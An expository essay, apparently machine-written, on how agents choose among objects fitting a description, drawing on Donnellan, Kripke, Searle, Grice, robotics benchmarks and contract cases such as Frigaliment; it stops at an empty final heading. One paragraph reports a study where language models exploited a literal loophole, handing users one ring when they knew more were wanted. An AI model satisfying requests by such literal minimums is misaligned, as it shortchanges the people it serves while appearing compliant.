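# Cheapest satisfier and intended referent in task instructions

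## The description, the candidates and the cost of each

When people want something done, they usually describe what they want and leave the listener to find it. If several things fit the description, the listener, who may be a colleague, a household robot or a software agent, has to choose one. An agent that saves effort will tend to choose the easiest, which is sometimes, but not always, what the speaker meant. Philosophers of language, psychologists, roboticists and researchers in automated planning have each worked on part of this problem, often under different names.

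In a small example, a speaker at a desk asks a helper, "Could you bring me the blue folder?" The room has two blue folders. Folder A is 3 steps from the helper and folder B is 5 steps away.

A *satisfier* is any object or outcome that fits the description in an instruction. Both folders are satisfiers, but a red folder and a blue mug are not. The *candidate set* is all the satisfiers available to the agent, here A and B. A third blue folder in a locked building across town fits the description but is outside the set because it is not available. The *cheapest satisfier* is the candidate with the lowest cost to the acting agent. If the only cost is the walk to the folder, that is A. The *intended referent* is the object or outcome the speaker meant, and the story so far does not show which folder that is. She may want B because it holds the contract she was reading this morning. She may also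 have no particular folder in mind and need somewhere to file loose papers, in which case the intended referent is whatever meets her unstated standard, perhaps that the folder be empty.

Research on how computers should generate descriptions already uses the term "intended referent". In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, a good description is accurate of the intended referent, and each attribute in it helps to distinguish that object from the "contrast set", the other things the listener might take it for. The speaker's phrase doesn't meet this standard, because "blue" fits two folders. In robotics, *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) calls this problem "instance ambiguity", which arises when an instruction uses a general class name with no distinguishing feature and the scene contains several objects of that class. The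 paper counts an instruction as unambiguous only if it maps to a single target object or one fixed set of them, which seems too strict for a speaker who would be happy with either folder. When several objects fit the description, the helper has to choose, but whether the choice matters depends on the speaker.

### The selection rule

Let X be the things within the agent's reach, let D(x) be true when x fits the description D, and let c(x) be the cost to the agent of delivering x. The candidate set and the rule of an effort-saving agent are then:

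C = {x ∈ X : D(x)}

x* = the x in C with the lowest c(x)

With c(A) = 3 and c(B) = 5, the rule picks A.

The description D has to cover the whole instruction, including the verb. Stone, in *Economy in embodied utterances*, gives the example "Take the rabbit out of the hat", spoken in front of several rabbits and more than one hat. Neither noun phrase identifies its referent on its own, but a rabbit can only be taken out of a hat it is in, and only one rabbit is in a hat. An agent that applied the rule to the full instruction would therefore find only the correct pair, while one that applied it to each noun phrase separately would reach for the nearest rabbit and the nearest hat.

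Even when D is stated properly, the rule uses only the words, the objects and the agent's own costs, not what the speaker meant. If she meant A, the helper brings A, which is correct. If she meant B and nothing else changes, the helper still brings A. When the helper moves to a chair across the room, 1 step from B and 7 from A, it brings B, whichever folder she meant. If her meaning is independent of where the helper sits and she is equally likely to want either folder, the rule picks the right one half the time, the same as choosing at random.

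An agent can choose the cheapest satisfier of a request even when it has enough information to predict what the speaker meant. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes an experiment in which models were instructed to keep as many of some object, such as gold rings, as they could while complying with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. On a literal reading, one ring is the cheapest satisfier of that request, though people who ask for some rings nearly always want more than one. When asked directly, in multiple-choice form, all but the smallest models predicted every time that the user wanted more than one. Yet Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024, handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000 to give. The instructions had set the model's goal against the user's, so the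 figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary assistant would behave this way.

### Three kinds of effort

In "cheapest satisfier", "cheapest" refers only to the effort of carrying out an instruction. The exchange also involves two other kinds of effort, and the three are easy to confuse.

The speaker puts effort into producing words. "The blue folder" is quicker to say than "the blue folder on the windowsill, under the printer manual". The listener puts effort into interpretation, such as looking round the room, noticing that there are two folders and wondering which one the speaker has been using. The agent puts effort into the action itself, the 3 steps or the 5. The object that takes the least interpretation may not be the one that takes the least action. If B lies in plain view and A is half hidden under a newspaper, a helper who takes the first blue folder they see will fetch B, which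 saves interpretation but means a longer walk.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) reports an experiment that measured the first two. Its 114 participants watched a grid of 24 changing values for four simulated drones and had to click any value that turned critical, with a voice assistant to help them. Some alerts named the problem in full ("drone 3, battery low"), and others left out the drone ("battery low"). Full alerts lasted 2845 milliseconds on average and short ones 1697, so short alerts saved the speaker a little over a second. Listeners needed 620 milliseconds longer after the end of a short alert to reach the right cell, but they still made their first correct click about 520 milliseconds sooner, measured from the start of the alert. The effort of acting made almost no difference because all the cells were about equally easy to click, whereas in the folder case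 that effort is what separates the candidates.

The cost of acting can be defined as concretely as the cost of speech. *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (2025) simulated a signaller who could either walk to an item or send a signal and let a partner go. The cost was the number of steps needed by whoever went.

Theories of conversation differ in whose effort they count. Older accounts of least effort held that speakers look for the shortest noun phrase that will let the listener pick out the object. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, objected that this treats speakers as if they worked alone. They proposed that speaker and listener minimize their combined work, from the first attempt at a description until both accept that the listener has understood it. On their account, a speaker who is short of time or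 cannot tell what will be clear may knowingly offer a poor description and let the listener help improve it. They do not count the effort of carrying out the instruction once it is understood. The *joint cost* of an instruction includes that effort too, covering everything speaker and listener do to reach the goal, which here is having the right folder on the desk. Adding four words takes the speaker more effort but may still lower the joint cost if it spares the helper a trip to A and back before the walk to B.

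### Why the rule is attractive

A planner is a program that takes a description of the present state and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions leading from one to the other. Engineers build planners to find the least-cost sequence. According to *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (2025), many current instruction-following systems translate a person's words into a formal goal and pass it to a planner. The goal for the folder might be that there is some x such that x is a folder, x is blue, and x is on the speaker's desk. Any blue folder on the desk satisfies this goal, so the planner can choose whichever is quickest to deliver.

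Funkquist, Ståhlberg and Geffner's *Learning to Ground Existentially Quantified Goals* (2024) comes closest to stating the selection rule formally. It studies goals that refer to objects by description, and it calls the replacement of each variable by a particular object a "grounding". The cost of a plan is its length, and the cost of a goal is the length of the shortest plan that reaches it. An optimal grounding is one whose resulting goal has the lowest cost. In one example, a robot on a grid must visit a cell of a given colour, and the cost of the task is the distance to the nearest such cell. The paper scores a grounding by dividing the cost of its resulting goal by the cost under an optimal grounding, so a perfect score is 1. Fetching folder B would score 5/3, or about 1.67, even if B were the folder the speaker wanted.

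The speaker said "the blue folder", which suggests that she expects the helper to be able to tell which one, but any blue folder satisfies the translated formula. A system can avoid this by choosing the object before planning. In the method described in *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, a language model writes the symbols of particular objects into the goal, and the planner then looks for an efficient way to reach it. The model may still pick the wrong folder, but the number of steps no longer determines the choice by default.

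Tests for robots have also rewarded the nearest match. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, set out recommendations for a task in which an agent must find an object of a named category, such as a chair, in a building it has not seen before. The score for an episode is

SPL = S × l / max(p, l)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, p is the length of the path the agent took, and l is the length of the shortest path to the *closest* object of that category. An agent that starts near one chair and stops at a distant one succeeds, but with a low score. On this measure a helper who walks straight to folder A earns 3/3 = 1, and one who walks straight to B earns 3/5 = 0.6.

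The working group made this choice because they wanted to measure recognition and navigation across common objects, and "find a chair" tests that better than "find this specific chair". But the criterion doesn't fit the scene they use to introduce the subject, where someone asks a home robot to check whether "my laptop" is on the desk and to bring it, and no other laptop would do. The any-instance criterion is still in use. One of the evaluations in *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) counts an episode as successful if the agent ends near an approved viewpoint of any object in the target category. *Personalized Instance-based Navigation Toward User-Specific Objects in Realistic Environments* (2024) instead makes the user's own object the target and uses a separate "category error" to record how often the agent stopped beside something else of the same kind. Under that measure, bringing A to a speaker who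 wanted B is an error.

Short instructions are common, and they make the rule more tempting because they leave so much open. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents, programs that edit software on a user's behalf. In 88% of them, the user stated the problem and little or nothing else. Only 7% of the tasks in two widely used benchmarks were as bare. Users rarely said how the program should behave once the fault was fixed, and including that information raised the success rate on bug fixes by 8 percentage points in controlled tests. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that agents tend to guess rather than confirm when the target is unclear.

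The best argument for choosing the cheapest satisfier is that very often any satisfier will do. Someone who asks for a pen to sign a form wants any pen that writes. If every candidate serves the speaker equally well, she loses nothing when the helper brings the cheapest one, and the helper saves a walk. Stopping to ask which pen she meant would be a nuisance.

### When the two come apart

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, tested a rule very close to the selection rule with speakers who had a goal of their own. In their grid-world puzzle, a person tries to reach one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and can ask an assistant to fetch keys or open doors. One of the assistants they programmed, the "efficient literal assistant", satisfies the request with the least effort.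 If asked to unlock the blue door, it unlocks the blue door nearest to itself.

Across 30 such problems, the efficient literal assistant chose the best key or door for the person's actual goal 65% of the time, compared with 97% for an assistant that also reasoned about which gem the person wanted. The literal assistant's plans were also 1.55 times as long as the goal-reasoning assistant's and took 1.58 times as much effort from the person. A version that picked at random among the matching keys and doors did about as badly, with plans 1.54 times as long. The efficient literal assistant minimises the steps needed to comply with the *request*, so it can quickly open a blue door that brings the person no closer to the gem. These figures are not a general error rate, because the researchers wrote many of the problems so that the words alone would be ambiguous.

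People can often recover what the words leave out. In the drone experiment, a listener using only the words of a short alert would have picked a correct cell 29.0% of the time, but participants' first click was correct 92.7% of the time. Some of that success may have come from reading the numbers on the screen, but participants had also been told in advance about some of the problems and could use that knowledge to work out what the alert left unsaid.

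The cheapest satisfier must be the intended referent when only one candidate fits the description. It is also a correct choice when the speaker wants anything that fits, provided that it meets whatever standard she left unsaid. The choice is harder when she has a particular folder in mind and two of them fit. One takes the helper 3 steps to reach and the other takes 5, but this doesn't indicate which folder she means unless something connects the helper's steps to her meaning. The helper has to look at evidence that the cheapest-satisfier rule leaves out, such as why she chose those words, or why she would send someone for a folder within her own reach.

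## What a speaker can mean by a description

Before the helper can weigh that evidence, it needs to know what question the evidence should help answer. The speaker at the desk could use the same words to ask for the blue folder in any of three situations.

If she means the folder with this morning's contract in it, the helper complies only by bringing that one. If any blue folder will do, perhaps because she wants to show a supplier the colour, the helper can bring either A or B. Or she may have no folder in mind but need somewhere to file loose papers. A blue folder full of old invoices would then fit her description but be no use to her, so the helper also has to meet her unstated standard.

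An agent that always takes the cheapest satisfier acts as if the speaker would accept any blue folder. Nothing in the phrase "the blue folder" supports that assumption.

### The book on the table

*Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966) separated two uses of phrases of the form "the so-and-so", and philosophers have argued about the distinction ever since. In *referential use*, the speaker has a particular thing in mind and uses the description to get the listener to pick it out, so a name or another description would work as well. In *attributive use*, the speaker is talking about whatever fits the description, so the description is essential.

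Donnellan's best-known example is the sentence "Smith's murderer is insane". Someone who has just found Smith's mutilated body, without knowing who killed him, may say this about whoever did it. Someone watching a man named Jones behave oddly while on trial for the murder may use the same sentence to talk about Jones. If Smith turns out to have killed himself, the person who found the body has said nothing about anyone, but the person in court has still said something about Jones that he could object to.

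The distinction applies to orders too. Donnellan's example is "Bring me the book on the table", given when there is no book on the table. If the speaker has a particular book in mind, the listener may still be able to carry out the order. He might find a book beside the table, bring it, and ask whether it is the one she meant. For the attributive use, Donnellan imagines that someone has told the speaker that a book is lying on a prized antique table, where nothing should be put. If the table is bare, nobody can obey the order. A book from the floor can't be the one she meant, because she meant only whatever book was on the table. Fetching one would also be pointless, since she wanted the table bare. The sensible response is to tell her that it already is.

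The referential case shows a weakness in the selection rule that the example of two blue folders doesn't. Suppose the contract is in a green folder and the speaker has misremembered the colour. The candidate set still contains A and B, and the rule still picks A. Because the green folder is outside the set, no method of choosing between A and B will find it.

Donnellan argues that a speaker can use a description attributively even when she believes she knows which object fits it. Everyone at the trial may believe that Jones is the murderer, but a speaker who argues that *anyone* who killed Smith so horribly must be insane is still using the description attributively. If the killer was someone else, and that person is insane, the speaker was right. In the same way, the woman who wants to show a supplier the colour may be picturing folder B because she sees it every day. If asked which folder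 she was thinking of, she would answer B, although A would have served her just as well.

A speaker can also refer to something with a description she knows is false of it. In Donnellan's example, a visitor who thinks the man on the throne is a usurper asks the man's followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?" They know whom the visitor means, and would know even if they too thought the man was a usurper. In a milder case, office staff may go on calling a machine "the new printer" for years after the company has bought a newer one, and an assistant that checks the purchase dates will send someone to the wrong printer.

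Referential use fails only in unusual conditions. Donnellan imagines a speaker who thinks he sees a man with a walking stick in the distance and asks whether the man is the professor of history. If the stick is really an umbrella, the question is still about that man. If the man is really a rock, Donnellan thinks the speaker has referred to the rock, though the question no longer has a proper answer. If nothing is there at all, he allows that the speaker may have referred to nothing. The office equivalent would be asking for the folder that holds a contract nobody ever printed. The helper can't bring that folder and needs to tell the speaker so.

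Attributive use doesn't quite amount to "any satisfier will do", either. "The book on the table" suggests that there is only one book. If the listener finds two on the antique table and takes the nearer one, the other is still where the speaker didn't want it. A speaker who didn't mind which one she got would more naturally ask for "a book" or "a blue folder".

### Kripke and Searle reply

Donnellan was arguing against Bertrand Russell's and P. F. Strawson's theories of descriptions. Russell held that a sentence of the form "the F is G" means that exactly one thing is F and that this thing is G. If nothing is F, or more than one thing is, the sentence is false. In 1977 Saul Kripke replied that Donnellan's examples don't, by themselves, refute Russell's account. In *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, Leth (2020) sets out Kripke's reply and then questions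 whether listeners have any use for it.

Kripke distinguished two senses of "what the description refers to". The *semantic referent* is the object that fits the description, given the conventions of the language. The *speaker's referent* is the object the speaker wants to talk about and, on Kripke's tentative definition (quoted in the lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan*), believes to be the semantic referent. In a simple case, the speaker intends only to speak of whatever fits the description. In a complex case, she intends to speak of a particular object that she believes fits, and she may be wrong. For example, she may say "the man drinking a martini" of someone whose glass holds water. She is then mistaken about the man, and Kripke saw no reason to conclude that "the" has a second meaning.

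He supported this with an example about names. Two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." Both are talking about the man they can see, but nobody would conclude that "Jones" is sometimes a name for Smith. If the difference between the speaker's referent and the semantic referent explains this exchange, it can also explain the martini case.

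John Searle objected that Donnellan's examples don't show two uses of descriptions. On his view, a speaker always refers to a thing under some description, but not always the one she utters. If she says "the man drinking a martini" and learns that his glass contains water, she will fall back on another description, such as "the man I'm looking at". Searle used the term "primary aspect" for the description she would not give up, and held that if nothing fits it, she has failed to refer. She utters the primary aspect in Donnellan's attributive cases but a different description in his referential cases, so the cases differ in how much of her intention she has put into words.

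Searle's version is the most useful of the three to anyone building a planner. If the speaker, on hearing that there are several folders, would fall back on "the one with this morning's contract in it", that description can replace "the blue folder" in the goal. Call it D′. The new candidate set is

C′ = {x ∈ X : D′(x)}

Only the folder with the contract, whatever its colour, fits D′, the description the speaker had in mind. The least-cost rule therefore now returns the right folder. It went wrong before because it started from the description she uttered. This remedy depends on knowing D′, which she hasn't said.

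Leth argues that listeners have no use for the semantic referent. A cooperative listener wants to know what the speaker has in mind and treats the conventional meaning of the words as a clue to it, usually the main one. He doesn't first work out which object the words denote and then ask whether the speaker meant a different one. In the martini example, he might have to taste the guests' drinks to work out whom the words denote. According to Leth, even a listener who picked the wrong man would defend himself better by arguing that he had good reason to think the speaker meant that man.

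### Humpty Dumpty

In 1968, Alfred MacKay objected to Donnellan's theory that a speaker can refer to a man as "the man drinking a martini" when he is drinking water. If she can do that, MacKay argued, it's unclear what would stop her from referring to anything by any words at all. *On Referring Referentially* (Woodfield 2019) reports that he compared Donnellan to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who says a word means just what he chooses it to mean. Donnellan's examples use descriptions that are almost right, as when the man has water in a martini glass. But MacKay could find nothing in the theory that required this, so a speaker might refer to a book as "the rock on the table". He preferred to say that a speaker who uses the wrong description may make known what she is talking about without having *referred* to it.

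Donnellan answered in the same year that what a person can expect to achieve limits what she can intend. Humpty Dumpty says "glory" to Alice and then explains that he meant "a nice knock-down argument". He had no reason to think she would understand him, so he can't have intended to tell her that. What a speaker can intend therefore depends on the audience. Donnellan pointed out that if he ended his own reply with "There's glory for you", readers who had followed the exchange would know exactly what he meant. The Open University uses the same argument to defend Paul Grice, who explained meaning through a speaker's intention to be understood. People cannot expect others to interpret them however they wish, so they cannot intend it either.

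*Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions* (2020) counts the belief in any such limit on what a speaker can intend to communicate as a common error. Woodfield takes a middle position, on which a description refers to the intended object only if it fits that object better than anything else in the context. This handles MacKay's example, since "the rock on the table" can't refer to a book when there is also a rock on the table. But a helper who went by best fit would still bring the wrong folder, because "the blue folder" fits A and B better than it fits the green folder with the contract in it.

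Much of this dispute makes no difference to a helper choosing among several folders. If the helper brings the book from beside the table, Donnellan would say that it has fulfilled the order, and a follower of Kripke could say that it has given the speaker what she meant, although no book fit the order as worded. The argument over whether a speaker can mean something she couldn't expect anyone to grasp affects who is to blame for a mistake, but the helper can act only on the evidence it has.

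Two parts of the dispute do affect how the helper should act. The first is whether the speaker is using the description referentially or attributively, which determines what to do when nothing fits or the best match is missing. If she means the folder with her contract and it has gone, a clean blue folder from the stationery cupboard is no substitute, but it would work if she wants to show someone the colour. The second is Donnellan's answer to MacKay, which bears on how far outside the candidate set the helper should look. She could reasonably expect a helper to see past a mistake about colour, particularly if the green folder has been on her desk all morning, but not to guess that "the blue folder" meant the stapler.

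Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, uses the term "public" referent for the object that the cues available to everyone at the time indicate the speaker means. A helper can be expected to identify this object. If the speaker means B but every available cue suggests A, a helper that brings A has made a reasonable mistake, though it still has to go back for B.

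### Standards that nobody stated

Donnellan's distinction doesn't cover the speaker who has no folder in mind but would reject some of the folders that fit. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the classic example in a note at section 70 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone tells him, "Show the children a game." He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order.

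Dice are an easy choice for a helper who has a pair in his pocket. The speaker had no particular game in mind, so the helper hasn't chosen the wrong one in the way that he might bring the wrong folder. Gambling with dice is also a game. If the helper has failed to comply, he has failed to meet a standard that the speaker didn't state and perhaps didn't think about.

Searle (1978) takes the example further in *Literal meaning*. A customer orders a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard but easy on the relish. The waiter brings it encased in a cubic yard of solid lucite, a clear plastic so hard that it takes a jackhammer to open. In another version, the hamburger is a mile wide, and the staff smash down the restaurant wall to slide in one edge. Searle is inclined to say that the restaurant has not obeyed the order, even though the customer spoke literally and the dish matches every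 word of the order.

Searle argues that adding conditions such as "and not encased in plastic" can't repair the order in general, because there is no end to the conditions one would have to add, and each relies on further assumptions. He concludes that a literal order has definite conditions of fulfilment only against a background of assumptions about how people live, and that the words don't contain those assumptions. The same order could have different conditions against a different background. For example, a museum that wanted a hamburger for permanent display might accept one encased in plastic.

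### Excluding what never crossed one's mind

One could argue that a speaker can't have meant to exclude what she never considered. On this view, the parent who objects to the dice has merely found out that she dislikes the result. The worry behind this argument is fair, because a listener should be able to know what an order requires when he receives it, and a speaker who can add exclusions afterwards could reject anything.

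But a test of conscious thought is too strict, because it applies to the games the parent included as well as the ones she ruled out. She probably wasn't thinking of hide-and-seek either, yet a helper who teaches the children hide-and-seek has plainly done as she meant. She may not have thought of any particular game, and the test would then imply that she meant none.

Wittgenstein suggests a better test later in the same book. A teacher tells a pupil to continue a series by adding 2, and after 1000 the pupil writes 1004. The teacher protests that he already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 should come next. Wittgenstein accepts this but denies that the teacher means he had thought about 1002 at the time. The teacher means something like "If someone had asked me then what number should follow 1000, I would have said 1002." Wittgenstein compares this to a man's claim that he would have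 jumped in after another person if that person had fallen into the water, which can be true even if the man had never thought about it.

On this account, the parent excluded dice if she would have said no had someone asked her at the time whether gambling would do. The result depends heavily on when the imagined question is put and how much she knows then. Asking her afterwards is less reliable, because her answer may reflect something that has happened since, such as one child losing his pocket money to another. Asking her beforehand, but with all the facts, gives a third result. She might have approved a card game, but refused it had she known that people play it for money. Her informed answer is a better guide to what she would be glad of, but it is further from anything she meant, and a helper that regularly relied on it would end up overruling her because of facts she didn't have.

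Only the speaker's answer to "Would folder A do?" bears on whether the helper complied, not her answer to "Which folder would you like best?" If the helper failed whenever the speaker would have preferred something else, only the best satisfier would count. Sometimes the speaker would have had no answer ready. Asked about a game with dice but no betting, the parent might say that she would have to think about it. In that case there is no fact about whether she excluded the game, so the helper can't find out by trying to imagine her answer.

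The background Searle describes is enough for a waiter to know that plastic is unacceptable. He knows that people eat hamburgers, so he doesn't need to imagine asking the diner. But that shared background doesn't show whether this particular parent minds dice. Her answer to the imagined question would, though the helper may have had no way of knowing it.

English contract law has a test that guards against this. In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander who interrupts two people making a bargain to suggest another term. A court may treat the term as already part of the contract if both of them would have silenced the bystander with a testy "Oh, of course!" Since both must give that answer, the test admits an exclusion only if it is obvious to the listener as well as the speaker. A diner and a waiter would both say it about the plastic,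 but whether a parent and a babysitter would both say it about dice depends on the people involved.

### Chicken at 33 cents a pound

In 1957 a Swiss importer bought frozen chicken from a New York company, which supplied the cheapest birds that fitted the description. The importer sued, and the opinion in *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (Friendly, 1960) opens with the question "what is chicken?" The buyer said the word meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying, while the seller said it meant any bird of that kind that met the contract's terms on weight and quality, including older hens fit only for stewing, which the trade also calls fowl.

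The two contracts were dated May 2. The first was for 75,000 pounds of birds weighing 2½ to 3 pounds each, at 33 cents a pound, and 25,000 pounds of smaller birds at 36½ cents. The second was for 50,000 more pounds of the larger birds, along with some smaller ones at 37 cents. When the first shipment reached Switzerland, the buyer found that the larger birds were stewing hens and protested. The seller shipped more stewing hens the next day.

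The seller's case rested partly on price. Young birds of the larger size then cost between 35 and 37 cents a pound, and the seller had obtained fowl at 30. At the contract price of 33 cents, the seller would have lost 2 to 4 cents on each pound of young chicken but made 3 cents on each pound of fowl. On the 75,000 pounds in the first contract, it would have lost $1,500 to $3,000 with young chicken or made $2,250 with fowl, before other costs. The buyer replied, correctly, that 33 was closer to 35 than to 30, but Friendly gave this little weight. He reasoned that the buyer must have expected the seller to make some profit and could not have expected it to take a loss on purpose.

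Unlike the dice player and the restaurant, the seller had asked what was meant. Its secretary, Bauer, testified that he asked Stovicek, who was passing on the buyer's order, what kind of chickens the buyer wanted, and Stovicek answered "any kind of chickens". Bauer then asked in German whether the order meant *Huhn*, a word that covers both broilers and stewing hens, and Stovicek said yes. The buyer argued that it had used the English word "chicken" in its German cables because it took the English word to be narrower. It also argued that Stovicek had no authority to interpret its order. Friendly held that the buyer could not rely on its cable to Stovicek to define the word and then disown Stovicek's explanation of it.

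The evidence of how the trade used the word was mixed. A buyer for a chain of Swiss cooperatives testified that he would understand "chicken" to mean a broiler, but in his own dealings he took care to write "broiler" when he wanted one. The operator of a New Jersey processing plant testified that everything is a chicken except a goose, a duck and a turkey. Federal grading rules listed stewing hens as a class of chicken, and the contract was for government-inspected Grade A birds.

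Dictionaries and witnesses supported both sides, so the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. As the plaintiff, the buyer had to show that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense. Friendly found that it had not done so and dismissed the complaint. He did not find that the buyer had wanted stewing hens. He thought it unnecessary to decide what the buyer had privately intended, and added that the seller's private belief would not have counted either unless it matched an objective meaning of the word. Dissenting in another case the next year, he suggested that he might better have decided the case on the ground that the two sides had never shared a meaning. The loss would then still have stayed with the buyer, because the seller had acted on its own reading with some justification.

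*Frigaliment* is therefore a poor precedent for a helper who wants to bring whatever is easiest to bring. The court upheld the seller's choice because the price made sense only for hens, an intermediary had approved any kind, and the buyer carried the burden of proof. It had to decide which of two companies, each looking after its own interests, should bear a loss. The woman at the desk isn't bargaining with her helper, and if she gets the wrong folder, she still doesn't have the one she meant, even if she couldn't have proved which one that was.

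### A rule against the worst satisfier

Even a seller who is free to choose among the things that fit a description is not always allowed to choose the worst of them. Under Section 243 of the German Civil Code, a debtor who owes something defined only by its kind, such as a ton of wheat or a case of wine, must deliver something of average kind and quality. Under the French Civil Code of 1804, such a debtor didn't have to give the best of the kind but could not offer the worst.

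American law has a similar rule for merchants. Section 2-314 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on which the states base their sales law, requires goods to pass without objection in the trade under the contract's description and to be fit for their ordinary purposes. Fungible goods such as grain, where one unit is as good as another, must also be of "fair average quality within the description". Under the official comment, a seller may include a fair share of the lowest quality but may not deliver only that. The comment also treats price as an excellent guide to the quality the parties had in mind when there is doubt, which is close to Friendly's reasoning about the hens. These terms apply even if the buyer said nothing, unless the merchants agree to exclude them.

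A helper could adopt the same default with a small change to the selection rule. Let q(x) be the quality of x and let m be the middling quality for things of that kind. The helper then chooses the cheapest member of

C_m = {x ∈ C : q(x) ≥ m}

Suppose a third blue folder, with a torn spine, is 1 step from the helper. Under the original rule, the helper takes the torn folder. Under the amended rule, it rejects that folder and takes folder A, which is 3 steps away. The helper walks 2 extra steps, but the speaker doesn't have to say that the folder should be in one piece. The helper still saves effort because it doesn't have to look for the best blue folder in the building.

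The amendment would not have helped the Swiss importer. Its hens were Grade A, and the dispute was over whether the description covered hens at all, which has to be settled before their quality matters. The amendment also doesn't rule out the dice, which may be of excellent quality, or the folder of old invoices, if that folder is sturdy and clean. Requiring fitness for ordinary purposes works better for the folder, since a folder's ordinary purpose is to hold papers and a full one can't hold any more.

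The ordinary standard may be wrong for a speaker with an unusual purpose. If she only wants to show a supplier the colour, the torn folder is as good as any, and the helper didn't need to walk 2 extra steps. The next section of the American code, 2-315, covers special purposes. If the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for, and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose them, the goods must be fit for that particular purpose. The buyer doesn't have to have stated the purpose explicitly, provided that the seller had reason to realise it.

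## What the choice of words reveals

A helper who doesn't know what the folder is for can still learn something from how the speaker asked for it. Suppose she asked for "the blue folder" and folder A has a torn spine. If she wanted A, she could have said "the torn folder", which is just as short and would have made clear which one she meant. Her choice of "blue" is therefore some evidence that she wants B.

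Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) is the classic account of how listeners draw conclusions like this. He argued that a conversation is usually a joint effort with some purpose, and that each person expects the other to contribute what that purpose requires at the time. He called this the cooperative principle and listed more specific maxims under four headings. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), say nothing they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

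In one of Grice's examples, A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. B replies that the friend is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. A assumes that B is cooperating, so A looks for a reason B would mention prison, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might give in to temptation. Grice called what a speaker suggests in this way without saying it an *implicature*.

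He regarded talking as a kind of purposeful, rational behaviour, so he expected the maxims to have counterparts in practical work. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Someone making a cake who needs sugar doesn't expect salt, and someone who needs a spoon doesn't expect a trick spoon made of rubber. A person mixing ingredients doesn't need a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth would be useful later. People also expect helpers to make clear what they are contributing and to be reasonably quick about it.

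Only the last of these four expectations favours the cheapest satisfier. If the rubber spoon is the nearest spoon, handing it over is quick but doesn't help with the cake. The screws example shows that a helper can bring too many as well as too few, so bringing extra can't make up for a lazy choice.

Grice also asked why people are entitled to these expectations. A driver struggling with a broken-down car may have some hope that a passing stranger will stop. Once he has joined her under the bonnet, she expects more of him, and more specific things. For a time Grice thought that conversation might rest on a similar tacit agreement, but he decided that too many exchanges, such as quarrels and letters, didn't fit. A request to a willing helper fits well, because the speaker and helper share an immediate aim. The maxims then apply to both the speaker's words and what the helper provides, so the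 helper can treat her choice of words as evidence.

### Descriptions that identify one thing

Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter's *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* restated the maxims for phrases used only to identify a physical object. Such a phrase should be accurate, distinguish the object from the alternatives, contain nothing unnecessary, and be short where possible. Dale and Reiter also preferred everyday category words, such as "dog" rather than "pit bull".

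When a speaker departs from these rules, the listener may look for a reason. If a room has only one table, "Sit by the table" is enough. Someone who hears "Sit by the brown wooden table" may wonder why the colour and material matter. But a speaker might say "Sit by the newly painted table" to warn the listener not to lean on it. Similarly, a speaker who asks for "the empty blue folder" when there is only one blue folder probably needs it to be empty. If the helper finds papers in it, he should mention them, even though he has no doubt about which folder she means.

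A phrase can fit exactly one thing and still be useless. Dale and Reiter borrow the example of a passenger who tells a stranger on the bus, "Get off one stop before I do." Only one stop fits, but the stranger can't tell which it is until it's too late. They therefore require that the listener know, or easily see, which object fits.

People don't follow the rule against unnecessary words very closely. Shown a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, they generally call the first "the white bird", though "the bird" would do. Dale and Reiter suggest this may happen because speakers start talking before they have looked at all the alternatives. A speaker might say "white" to rule out the black cup, then notice the white cup and add "bird". That word alone rules out both cups, but she has already said "white".

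Finding the shortest adequate phrase can also take a lot of work. If an object has 20 known attributes and the shortest description needs four of them, a program that tries every combination in order of length has to check more than 6,000. Dale and Reiter recommended a simpler procedure, which goes through the attributes in a fixed order, keeps each one that rules out something new, and stops when only the target is left. With colour first on the list, it also produces "the white bird".

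Word order seems to affect how many unnecessary words people use. Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics*, discuss evidence that English speakers often say "the red dress" when there is only one dress, while Spanish speakers are less likely to say *el vestido rojo*. Their explanation is that a Spanish speaker who has said *vestido* has already identified the dress and can stop, while an English speaker who has said "red" still has to say the noun. An extra colour word in English is therefore weaker evidence of a special requirement than "newly painted" or "empty", which people don't add out of habit.

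Listeners use adjectives while the speaker is still talking. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues describe an experiment by Julie Sedivy in which people saw a tall cup, a short cup, a tall pitcher and a key. When they heard "Give me the tall", they looked at the tall cup before hearing the noun. The pitcher was tall too, but it was the only pitcher, so a speaker who wanted it would have had no reason to mention its height.

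### Taking the rabbit out of the hat

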